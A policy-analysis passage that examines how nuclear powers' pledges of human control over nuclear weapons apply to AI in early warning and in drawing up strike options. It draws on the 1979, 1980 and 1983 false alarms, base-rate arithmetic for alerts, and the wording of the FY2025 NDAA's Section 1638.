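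### How far "informing" and "executing" extend

In the narrow sense, informing a decision means only telling the leader something during the emergency conference and the briefing. The broad sense also includes producing that information, starting with the satellite that detects a heat plume.

The 2022 wording favors the broad sense because it covers actions critical *to* informing, which need not be part of the briefing itself. Collecting sensor data is the clearest example, since the officers would have nothing to report without it. The wording also has no time limit, and planners who model the effects of a strike years before a crisis help inform the president who later reads their menu of options. It should cover filtering as well, because a program that discards a signal as noise keeps it from reaching the president.

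This broad reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "consistent with long-standing policy". Machines already did nearly all of the United States' early-warning work in 2022, so the country would have immediately broken a pledge that required close human control of every action critical to informing. Either "informing" starts late in the process, or it starts with the sensors and "control and involvement" requires rather little at that stage, perhaps only that an officer checks the automated display and telephones the sensor site.

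The second option seems better. Under it, the phrase "critical to" adds meaning, and the promise matches what American officers actually do. It also makes the promise a useful limit on change, because if long-standing policy is the measure, a government that removed the officer's check would fall below the standard it claimed in 2022. But outsiders know that standard only in outline, so they would struggle to show that a government had fallen below it.

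Some advocates of more AI in nuclear work accept human control over execution and focus on using AI to inform decisions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions and execution probably outweigh the benefits, but that the Pentagon should use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. That would not necessarily conflict with the 2022 promise, because officers who question a model's analysis and write their own assessment still control what reaches the president. It would conflict if the model's output went into the briefing and nobody had the knowledge or time to challenge it.

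"Executing" is easier to define than "informing." It starts when the president gives the order and covers turning the order into a message, sending it, authenticating it and launching. It almost certainly ends at launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight and a promise of human control over the flight would be impossible to keep.

### "Control and involvement" or "in the loop"

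The working paper joins "control" and "involvement" with "and", so a government must provide both. "Involvement" alone would be weaker than "control". It adds little where someone already has real control, since a person can hardly control an action without being involved in it, but it may add something where control is remote. For example, an engineer who set a program's alarm threshold five years ago has some control over what it does today, but is not involved when it sounds the alarm.

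In a warning center, an officer in the loop must confirm a detection before the software can pass it on, while an officer on the loop can only cancel a report that the software sends by itself. A government could plausibly claim that the officer on the loop has both control and involvement, so the British and French promise may allow an arrangement that the American one forbids.

"In the loop" is weaker in a different respect, because an officer who confirms every detection without looking is still in the loop but hardly controls anything. "Control" is therefore the better basis for objecting to unexamined approvals, although "in the loop" is the firmer rule about whether a machine may act first.

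American officials may have seen no difference between the two phrases. They switched from one to the other within three months, in documents meant to express the same policy, and endorsed the older phrase again in Seoul in 2024. Britain and France have not switched in the commitments that the Arms Control Association quotes, so any difference in meaning could matter more for them.

Saltini and Pan object to both phrases. They argue that operators can trust a system too much or too little, and that promises of human control create "a false sense of security" because they do not show that the risk of an accidental launch is low. But in their own method, an operator who checks the source data is one of the barriers between a false warning and a launch, so a promise that kept such an operator in place would lower the risk. A stronger objection is that the 2022 sentence doesn't require the operator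 to have access to the source data.

### Whose decisions the texts cover

"Sovereign" describes the state that decides but doesn't specify who decides for it. The word is most likely there to make clear that each country's decision is its own, which allies with separate arsenals would want to record in a joint text. The word also explains why the sentence could be reused so easily in Seoul, where Pakistan could endorse it without changing any title or office.

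The American versions are more definite because they name the president. If someone else made the decision under authority given in advance, the 2022 working paper would still cover it as a decision of the state, but the Posture Review and the 2026 report, read literally, would not. The American wording could be meant to rule out any other decision-maker, but a text about how to treat the president's decisions is weak evidence that nobody else may make one.

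The pledges also cover different kinds of decision. "Concerning nuclear weapons employment" is a loose phrase that could include choosing targets, holding back, or preparing a second strike. "Initiate and terminate" clearly includes an order to stop, which the pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima leaves out. It less clearly covers changes during a nuclear war, such as switching targets, though each new strike could count as initiating employment again.

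### The American wordings of 2022 and 2026

The Posture Review promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The 2026 report drops the words "all actions critical to" and promises one "in all cases" and "for informing and executing" those decisions.

Removing "critical" can make the promise wider, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it unimportant. The phrase "in all cases" also seems to allow no exceptions. Read literally, the promise requires a human in the loop for everything that informs the president, including minor steps.

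The 2026 wording can also make the promise narrower. The 2022 text promises a human in the loop for each critical action, while the 2026 text promises "a human", singular, for informing and executing as whole activities. Suppose software assesses a warning and writes the briefing, and one officer reads it to the president. This breaches the 2022 wording unless a human is also in the loop for the assessment, which is clearly critical. Under the 2026 wording, the government could answer that the officer is the human in the loop for informing.

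The wide reading is hard to believe if taken literally, because satellites and ground stations already process data without anyone approving each step. In 2022, officials could say that those steps were not "critical." Without that word in the pledge, they can keep the promise only by taking "a human in the loop" to mean a human somewhere in the process, which leads back to the narrow reading.

"In all cases" probably refers to circumstances, which would mean that the promise holds in a surprise attack, in a limited regional strike, and when the president is hard to reach. This improves on the 2022 wording, which does not explicitly cover emergencies, when the pressure to let machines act alone would be greatest.

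The new wording may not have been meant to change anything. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 sentence as a reaffirmation of existing policy. In February 2026, a senior defense official told *The Washington Post* that it "remains the Department's policy" to have a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. That version leaves out informing and executing, yet the official presented it as existing policy. Officials who shorten the sentence this freely may not attach much weight to "critical". Other governments, however, have only the words to go on. The safest conclusion is that the 2026 text is firmer about emergencies but gives those governments less to rely on at any particular stage.

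It is also the best available guide to current policy, because the 2022 Posture Review is still the last formal one. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan another and thought the first Trump administration's declaratory policy "was very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). That review could produce yet another wording.

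### Section 1638 and the bills after it

Congress adopted its own version in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. The section, which became law on 23 December 2024, declares that under US policy the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways this could happen: through how weapons systems function, through "the validation of communications from command authorities", or through weakening "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

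This wording is the strictest on execution. A positive action is something a person does, such as sending the message or turning a key, so failing to press a stop button would not count. That rules out a launch system that fires unless someone intervenes, while "control and involvement" might allow one. "Actions" is plural, which fits the existing practice of several people handling an order.

The policy does not require human action in informing the president. It covers only AI, so an automatic launch mechanism built from fixed rules could fall outside it, depending on how officials define AI. The phrase "should not compromise" leaves room to argue that a particular use of AI keeps the principle intact. The section does not order officials to act, require reports, or set penalties. The website CustomsMobile, which reproduces federal law, prints the policy statement as a note to section 491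 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces.

Supporters have read more into the section than it contains. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* that the section requires nuclear weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but the section doesn't use that phrase. Encode, another advocacy group, which helped develop the provision, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy keeps final authorization with humans while allowing AI in early warning. Its account is useful evidence of what some supporters intended, but Encode also had a reason to present the result as a victory.

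Encode's reading of final authorization is close to the text, since a policy about executing "decisions by the President" implies that the president decides. The text is more limited on early warning. Congress said that AI could "strengthen the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks", which may mean only protecting the networks from hackers, not letting AI interpret what the sensors detect. Congress said in the same passage that AI could make planning more efficient. Planning produces the options a president chooses from, so Congress was encouraging the use of AI in part of what the 2022 formula calls informing.

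No later statute appears to have extended the policy. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists nothing in it on AI or human control, though the article covers only notable provisions. The House Armed Services Committee did ask the secretary of defense to report by the end of 2025 on plans to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2026 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2025). The request was in the committee's report on the bill, not in the bill itself.

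The fiscal 2027 act could change this. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the act, and on 22 July the House passed its own by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to write limits on military AI into the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

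## Early warning and attack assessment

Pledges limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons do not cover early warning. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers it if sensor processing counts as "critical to informing" that decision. How officers responded to false alarms from American and Soviet systems between 1979 and 1983 is the best guide to what human control means in early warning.

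### How software turns a signal into a warning

When a satellite detects heat, software compares it with the recorded signatures of earlier missile launches, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar signatures. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, explains that a system that reacts only to very close matches may miss a launch, while a more sensitive one gives officers many irrelevant detections to sort through.

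The United States chose sensitive warning systems and relied on people to evaluate what they detected. In 1980 officers did this at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command center, its backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. They conferred by telephone in missile display conferences. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences, almost seven a day, and another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America.

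If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater listed four such conferences from 1979 and 1980. In October 1979, a radar tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the system reported a launch and a point of impact. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. The projected path of one looked unusual, and people had to judge what the missiles were for. The alarms behind the other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, began inside NORAD's own computers. The last step, a missile attack conference that includes the president, had never taken place.

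The satellites and the coastal radars that detect submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. The three posts other than NORAD also received NORAD's analysis of the same data, so their duty officers could compare two separate displays of a submarine attack. The remaining sensors sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its conclusions.

### Where machine learning comes in

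Machine-learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that engineers write. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) lists several uses that nuclear states probably want from it in early warning and attack assessment: vetting possible launches before officers inform their leaders, spotting launch preparations in satellite images, and distinguishing one type of attack from another. Saltini also cites General Cotton of Strategic Command, who said that AI could automate the collection and processing of data in NC3 while a human stayed in the loop.

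In a background paper for the February 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson said that American commands had used narrow AI tools for years to process signals intelligence and early-warning data. They did not say how many of these tools learn from data and how many follow fixed rules. Workshop participants thought that the United States was probably exploring machine learning for its nuclear forces, but that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI.

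Evidence on other countries is thinner and older. Saltini's 2023 survey of official and expert writing, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found French official sources that described a use for AI in early warning. It also found Chinese official sources that stressed better strategic warning but, in her summary, did not mention AI. For Britain and Russia, she found only expert opinion on the subject. Expert opinion that AI would help detect threats is weak evidence that a government has installed it.

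Herbert Lin of Stanford University wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the public does not know how any particular nation uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control. For early warning, the public therefore does not know whether a learned model decides which detections officers see, how often such a model is wrong, or whether officers can still look at the data behind its output.

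The workshop's participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, unlike planning, targeting and decision support. They were thinking of rule-based software that merges data streams, and they became more worried when they discussed generative AI. "Low-stakes" is an odd label for early warning, because its errors can put bomber crews in their aircraft within minutes.

Machine learning also complicates the meaning of "high confidence." A NORAD commander who reports high confidence has considered whether the sensors are working and whether they agree. A neural network's confidence score comes from the same data and software as the warning itself, so it cannot be used to check them. Horowitz and colleagues noted that an attacker can use false data to make such a network misidentify something with high confidence.

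### Simulated missiles, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a mass missile attack on the United States. Simulated data had entered the live warning system, though accounts differ on how. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training exercise tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, which introduces declassified documents on the episode, attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system.

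Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. About six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any incoming missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. Staff at the radar sites also told the warning center that they had detected no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Tensions with Moscow were low at the time, and some officers were skeptical from the start.

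Six minutes would be half of the roughly 12 minutes available before a launch order if a submarine near the coast had fired the missiles.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC indicated that submarines had launched two missiles at the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. SAC officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

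The cause was a computer chip that the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, later priced at 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that assembled these messages, and it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

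Hart and Goldwater reported that all the command posts recognized the data as false within minutes, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing. The numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. The command posts also had different numbers, although they should all have received the same message.

After the officers had decided there was no threat, the procedures continued, and the officers did not control every step. The duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Convening the conference triggered other steps, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

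Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC crews started their engines a second time. According to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, officers did not escalate this warning to a threat assessment conference.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO witnesses told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering a strike. But an adversary who noticed bombers preparing to leave might not have known why, which could have been dangerous at a time of tension.

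The senators also asked whether officers who were good at dismissing false data would have recognized a real attack in the middle of it. They did not have an answer. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was uneasy about the "complacency" with which officials handled such alerts. Experience with false alarms makes people better at rejecting them but may also make them slower to believe a true one.

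### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. The new Soviet warning satellites had reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to validate such warnings before they went to the main warning center.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep natural light out, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that reflected sunlight still reached the sensors. This explanation is a reconstruction, but the Soviet response fits it. The next year Moscow apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile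 fields from a different angle, so that reflections could not blind both at once.

Petrov decided that the warning was false, mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground-based radars, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, the episode lasted 25 minutes and he reported a false alarm to his superiors.

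Popular accounts often describe Petrov as the only barrier to a Soviet launch, which is probably an exaggeration. Other officers had procedures for verifying an alert, and some historians believe Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Forden and colleagues add that the General Staff may have received the warnings automatically, because its officers seem to have been calling Petrov for information. His judgement still mattered, since a senior officer who called the bunker would have wanted to know what the officer in charge believed.

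### Judging a warning from its conclusion alone

In all of these cases, people rejected the warning with the help of information from outside the part of the system that had failed. Future software could combine all the sensor data and give an officer a single conclusion, such as "attack under way, 200 missiles, high confidence". Whether the officer could still catch an error would depend on where it entered the system.

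Lin thinks an AI integrating all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the 1979 exercise for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the data a real attack would produce, so nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. That is right if the tape supplies all the program's inputs. But in 1979 the real radars and satellites were still working and had detected nothing. A program connected directly to them, as well as to the computer with the simulated data, would have had conflicting inputs, and good software should report a conflict. The lesson of 1979 for AI is therefore narrower than Lin suggests, namely that if all the data pass through one point before the software analyzes them, an error there can mislead both the software and the officer who relies on it.

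Better analysis would not have helped in June 1980, because the chip corrupted the message after NORAD's computers had finished. A SAC officer who had only NORAD's conclusion would have had no second display to compare it with, but could still have telephoned NORAD, as SAC's officers did. That check takes little effort, but it works only if the person who answers has different data.

In Petrov's case, an officer given only the conclusion would still have known that the warning was of five missiles, because attack assessment includes the size of an attack. He would not have known that the warning came from the satellites alone or that the radars had found nothing. Petrov's main argument, that a real attack would be larger, happened to be right but would be a poor general rule. An enemy might launch a small strike, and software that rejected every attack of five missiles would miss it.

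In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts, each requiring a response. Nobody can know, but a large number of alerts probably makes each one harder to check, and time pressure probably strengthens automation bias. In exercises described in Saltini's 2023 report, experts from the five nuclear powers asked for separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data. Given the choice, many also went back to traditional early-warning systems. The participants were analysts, scholars and defense practitioners in a workshop, so their behavior is only a rough guide to a duty officer's.

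### How often an alert would be real

An accurate warning system can still produce mostly false alerts, because nuclear attacks are extremely rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. If the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, about 99% of its alerts will be false.

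Over a million days there would be about one real attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Of roughly 101 alerts, one would be real. Written as a formula, with *p* for the daily chance of attack, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the daily false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

which comes to about 1%. If false alarms were 100 times rarer, there would be about one real alert and one false alarm in a million days, and an alert would be real about half the time. The table changes one assumption at a time and adds a second sensor in the last two rows.

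| Assumptions | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% |
| Detection rate rises from 99% to 99.99% | 1% |
| False alarms fall to 1 day in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 a day, as it might in a severe crisis | 91% |
| A radar also reports an attack; it detects 99% of real ones and wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms | 91% |
| The same radar, but in 1 false alarm in 10 a shared fault affects both sources | 9% |

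For an event this rare, a better detection rate barely makes an alert more believable. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as does adding an independent second source. If a fault affects both sources in even a tenth of false alarms, most of the benefit of having two is lost. The American procedure therefore uses sources that rely on different physical principles. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to pass both sources through one learned model and count the result as two confirmations.

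The example is limited because nobody knows the real chance of an attack, and the fourth row shows how strongly the answer depends on it. An alert that is almost certainly false in a quiet year could be more likely true than false in a war, even with the same equipment. Another limit is that false alarms could cluster in a crisis, when forces move, sensors change position and an enemy has a reason to feed in false data.

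Warnings in practice also carry more information than "attack" or "no attack". In June 1980, the way the numbers kept changing was evidence of a fault. The starting case also assumes fewer alarms than the United States had at the time. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in about 21 months, or about one every five months. At that rate, with the same chance of attack, only about 1 such conference in 6,000 would concern a real attack.

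Officers should still take the alert seriously when the chance of an attack is only 1%. The chance was one in a million before the alert, so an attack is now nearly 10,000 times more likely. That can justify reversible steps, such as sending crews to their bombers, while officers look for other evidence, but it is a very poor reason to launch missiles that nobody can recall.

### The case for more automation

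The same arithmetic gives the best argument for using AI here. If a learned model could make false alarms 100 times rarer, an alert would be far more likely to be real, and officers would spend less time on false ones. A human-control pledge that excluded such a model might leave leaders with worse warnings. Horowitz and colleagues argue more generally that automation, when states use it properly, can make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time.

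The history of false alarms supports automation in early warning more than critics of AI usually admit. People made the mistakes behind the 1979 alarm, and GAO witnesses blamed "lax test procedures" as well as a faulty chip for the false warnings of that period. Many of the repairs were automatic. Engineers added programs that traced each message from input to transmission, and error-checking codes that exposed corrupted data. They installed an alarm that told NORAD's staff whenever the system sent out an attack warning, which the staff previously had no way of knowing. They also changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack. Other changes, including a separate facility for testing software away from the live system, guarded against human mistakes. Soviet engineers also modified hardware and software to filter out rare reflections. A strict ban on automation would have ruled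 out several of these improvements.

The argument that AI would give the president more time is weaker. Lin accepts that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster. If it did in one minute what took six in 1979, the president could have five more minutes, which is a lot when the total may be less than ten. But software cannot make a radar detect a missile before it rises into view, which for an intercontinental missile is about ten minutes after launch. Waiting for two independent sources therefore takes at least that long, however fast the computers are.

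The saved minutes also might not go to the leader. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions and leave less time for thought. The workshop's organizers concluded that nobody had tested the promised gains against other ways of getting them. One alternative is to change the nuclear forces. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous.

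A low false-alarm rate is also very hard to prove. To be 95% sure that a system gives false alarms on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, engineers would need about 82 years of operation without a false alarm. For 1 day in 1,000,000, they would need more than 8,000 years. They can replay recorded data faster than real time, and Forden and colleagues noted that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of records of the natural events that confuse satellites. Such records would help a model learn about sunlight and clouds, but would help much less with false alarms caused by a misplaced training tape or a failing chip. No one has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to simulate one, and the model would learn any errors in the simulation.

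It makes sense to add learned software as a separate check while officers keep their direct view of the sensors, but this is not automatically safer. If either system can trigger an alarm, there will be more false alarms than before. If both must agree, there will be far fewer false alarms, but the country will miss more real attacks, about 2% instead of 1% if each system detects 99%. A country with submarines that can retaliate later can tolerate the extra missed attacks more easily than one that depends on launching before its silos are hit.

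### Which pledges cover warning

A command chain with no people between the sensors and the leader would still fit the pledges that cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin says it would also technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, or a promise of political control such as Britain's, although the leader would have only the software's recommendation to rely on.

The false alarms are good evidence that sensor processing is critical to informing a leader's decision, and therefore that the 2022 wording covers it. In 1980, a tiny fault in the equipment that transmitted NORAD's results sent crews to their bombers twice, and it would have misinformed national leaders if officers had not caught it. If a step is critical when an error in it could change the decision, then detection, filtering, matching and transmission are all critical.

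No officer could have checked every digit in NORAD's test messages, so a reasonable requirement at this stage is that someone be able to catch an error before it reaches decision-makers.

American officials have described their system in roughly those terms, though they were not interpreting the 2022 text. Time reported that Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in 1980 that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give misleading indications, but that nobody would take an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater wrote that trained personnel evaluated the data "at every step of the process" and that only they could order a response. Cotton's remarks about automated processing and a human in the loop likewise describe machines preparing the data and people judging it. The older statements help show what "long-standing policy"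 meant to the United States when it made the 2022 promise.

However, they are not an official definition. Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning information. Participants in the 2025 workshop, including some from the US government, knew of no agreed account of what the pledges mean in practice. French official interest in AI for early warning suggests that France sees no basic conflict between that use and human control, but Saltini's survey does not link the interest to the 2022 promise.

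On the most plausible reading of the 2022 text, the three governments may replace rule-based filters with learned ones as long as officers still assess the result. Their claim to be keeping the pledge would be weaker if those officers lost their separate sensor displays or had nobody with independent data to call. The text mentions neither safeguard.

An officer's approval also does not help when a filter wrongly discards a real launch as noise, because no alert appears for the officer to approve. A person could control that part of the process only by reviewing samples of the data the filter discarded or by watching a second source that does not pass through it.

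## Options and recommendations put before a leader

Even when a warning is correct, a leader still has to choose a response, usually from options that other people prepared long before. American officials spend years narrowing the possible strikes to the few in the president's black book. Software that took over some of this work could shape the president's decision without making it.

### How the menu takes shape

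Each step of peacetime planning, from the president's guidance to the lawyers' review, removes some possible strikes. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that planners develop several courses of action for decision-makers to compare. In a crisis the options narrow again, because advisers have only minutes to brief the president and can't describe every option with equal care. They also choose which intelligence to mention and may say which option they prefer.

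A language model could summarize intelligence reports for a leader's advisers, and another program could estimate the chance that an enemy will launch within the hour. Retargeting software could match weapons to new targets when mobile missiles move. The American military already uses software for a similar job in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using the Maven Smart System, which helps soldiers identify targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people.

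Damage estimates can also change which options a leader sees. In the earlier invented example, a strike had a damage expectancy of about 0.69. If new software lowered the estimated chance of getting through the defenses from 0.95 to 0.6, the damage expectancy would fall to about 0.44. If planners required a damage expectancy of at least 0.6, they would drop the option, and the president might never learn of it.

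A program that ranks the options relies on estimates as well as facts, and nobody on an emergency call could tell whether those estimates were right. Suppose it scores each option by its expected loss. Striking now has a loss of 40, and waiting has a loss of 100 if the enemy launches and zero if it doesn't. Waiting scores better if the chance of an enemy launch is below 40%. A program that estimates the chance at 35% will put waiting first, and one that estimates it at 45% will put striking first.

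The scores of 40 and 100 matter just as much, because they imply that suffering an attack is two and a half times as bad as making one. That is a moral and political judgement that belongs to the president, but a ranked list leaves it hidden in the scoring.

### What officials want and what analysts infer

Official statements about AI in NC3 mostly concern data handling. Saltini reports that General Cotton of Strategic Command was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernizing NC3, but the uses she attributes to him are data processing and faster sharing with allies. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, a later commander, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI. He named these as two items in a list, which doesn't show that he meant to use AI to choose nuclear options. Congress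 came closer to describing that use in 2024, when it said that AI could make nuclear planning more efficient.

Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI and nuclear policy at the White House and the State Department, said in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast, that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" (nuclear command, control and communications). He thought it would greatly help early warning and detection, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. He did not discuss software that recommends a strike to the president, which falls between detecting an attack and deciding how to respond.

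Saltini writes that nuclear states see AI as particularly valuable for evaluating courses of action against a detected threat, but that no specific official American source ties AI to the nuclear domain. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that advances in AI could improve how early-warning information is processed, verified and presented. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks that the military is adding AI to systems that predict an adversary's launch. Such systems would also help identify what to disable before the launch, so their predictions could add a preemptive strike to a leader's options.

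Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, are more cautious. They told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also said the Pentagon had used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in operations in Iran.

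There is public evidence of AI that prepares data for nuclear commands and of AI that helps plan conventional strikes. It is reasonable to infer that someone will combine the two to rank nuclear options, but the evidence does not show this directly.

### A free choice from a menu that software wrote

Suppose the president has eight minutes to choose a response. Software has evaluated twenty options and shows three. It lists a limited nuclear strike first, with "82% confidence", and leaves out the option of sending the bombers into the air and waiting for radar confirmation. The president reads all three, asks good questions, rejects the first and orders the second.

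The president formally controlled the decision, because nobody overrode the choice and no machine could have launched without it. But the software had already excluded seventeen responses, and the president couldn't choose an option that nobody had mentioned. This is the main argument against pledges that cover only the decision, and it applies even when the president is careful and the software works properly.

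Leaving an option off the list probably influences a leader's decision more than ranking it low. A leader who has time can read the whole list and disagree with the order, but the list doesn't show what was left out. Ranking matters more as time runs short, because a hurried leader may not read past the top.

The 82% confidence figure is also ambiguous. It could be the chance that the weapons arrive, the chance that the enemy then backs down, or the chance that the program would give the same answer if someone ran it again. A president could easily mistake the chance of getting the same answer for the chance that the enemy backs down.

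The argument has limits, because a president can choose to do nothing yet, even if the list doesn't say so, and can ask for an option that isn't on it. An adviser who knows the black book well would notice a missing option. The danger is therefore greatest when software writes new options during a crisis, and when nobody on the call has seen the longer list. In a slow regional war, staff might have days to draw up their own alternatives.

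### Which wordings cover the menu

This arrangement fully satisfies the line Biden and Xi agreed in 2024, since a human controls the decision to use the weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, described the 2024 line on ChinaTalk as simpler and "less expansive" than the American commitment. The arrangement also satisfies India's October 2026 wording, that humans should take the decision, and it fits Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding because a person is "involved".

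India's February statement covers more, because choosing which targets go into a plan is arguably one of the "decisions regarding nuclear weapons". If software chose the targets and no person could change the list, India would struggle to say that this decision was under human control.

Britain's pledge of "human political control" is met as long as ministers make the final choice. Under the Chinese white paper, whoever approved the software could bear the "ultimate responsibility" for the options it offers. Russia's "decisive role" for human judgment is harder to apply. The president chose among three options, but the software had already limited the choice to those three, and the phrase gives no way to weigh the president's judgment against the software's selection. Pakistan's "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons is the hardest to reconcile with a list of options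 that nobody could examine.

The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers the list of options put before a leader. Giving a leader that list clearly informs the decision, though people can argue about whether a satellite does. This step is also critical, since a mistake in the list could change what the leader orders. "Control and involvement" should then mean that a person can add, remove and reorder options before the leader sees them. The same applies to options that planners prepare in peacetime.

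The American phrase "a human in the loop" is easier to satisfy, because an officer who glances at the software's list and approves it is in the loop. The 2022 Posture Review applied the phrase to each critical action, so it should require a separate approval for the choice of options. Its pledge also began with "In all cases", according to the sentence read out on ChinaTalk, so it already covered emergencies before the 2026 report. Under the looser 2026 text, one officer who reads the software's list to the president could be enough.

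The policy in Section 1638 does not cover the menu of options presented to the president, because it requires human action only in executing the president's decisions. A pledge of human control over the whole NC3 system would cover the menu, but its drafters would still have to explain what controlling a menu involves.

### The reply that staff have always filtered the options

Supporters of AI decision support can reply that no president has ever chosen from a complete list of options. Officers decide what goes into the black book and advisers decide what to say on the call, and hardly anyone claims that this ends presidential control. If people can filter the options without breaking the pledges, software that people supervise should be able to as well.

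No government could keep a promise to show its leader everything. Human staff also have faults, such as a preference for familiar plans, and some software might correct them. Software could also give a leader more options. Strategic Command can't put together a very large strike against new objectives during a crisis, so a leader who needs a new plan might be better off with one drafted by software than with an old plan that doesn't fit.

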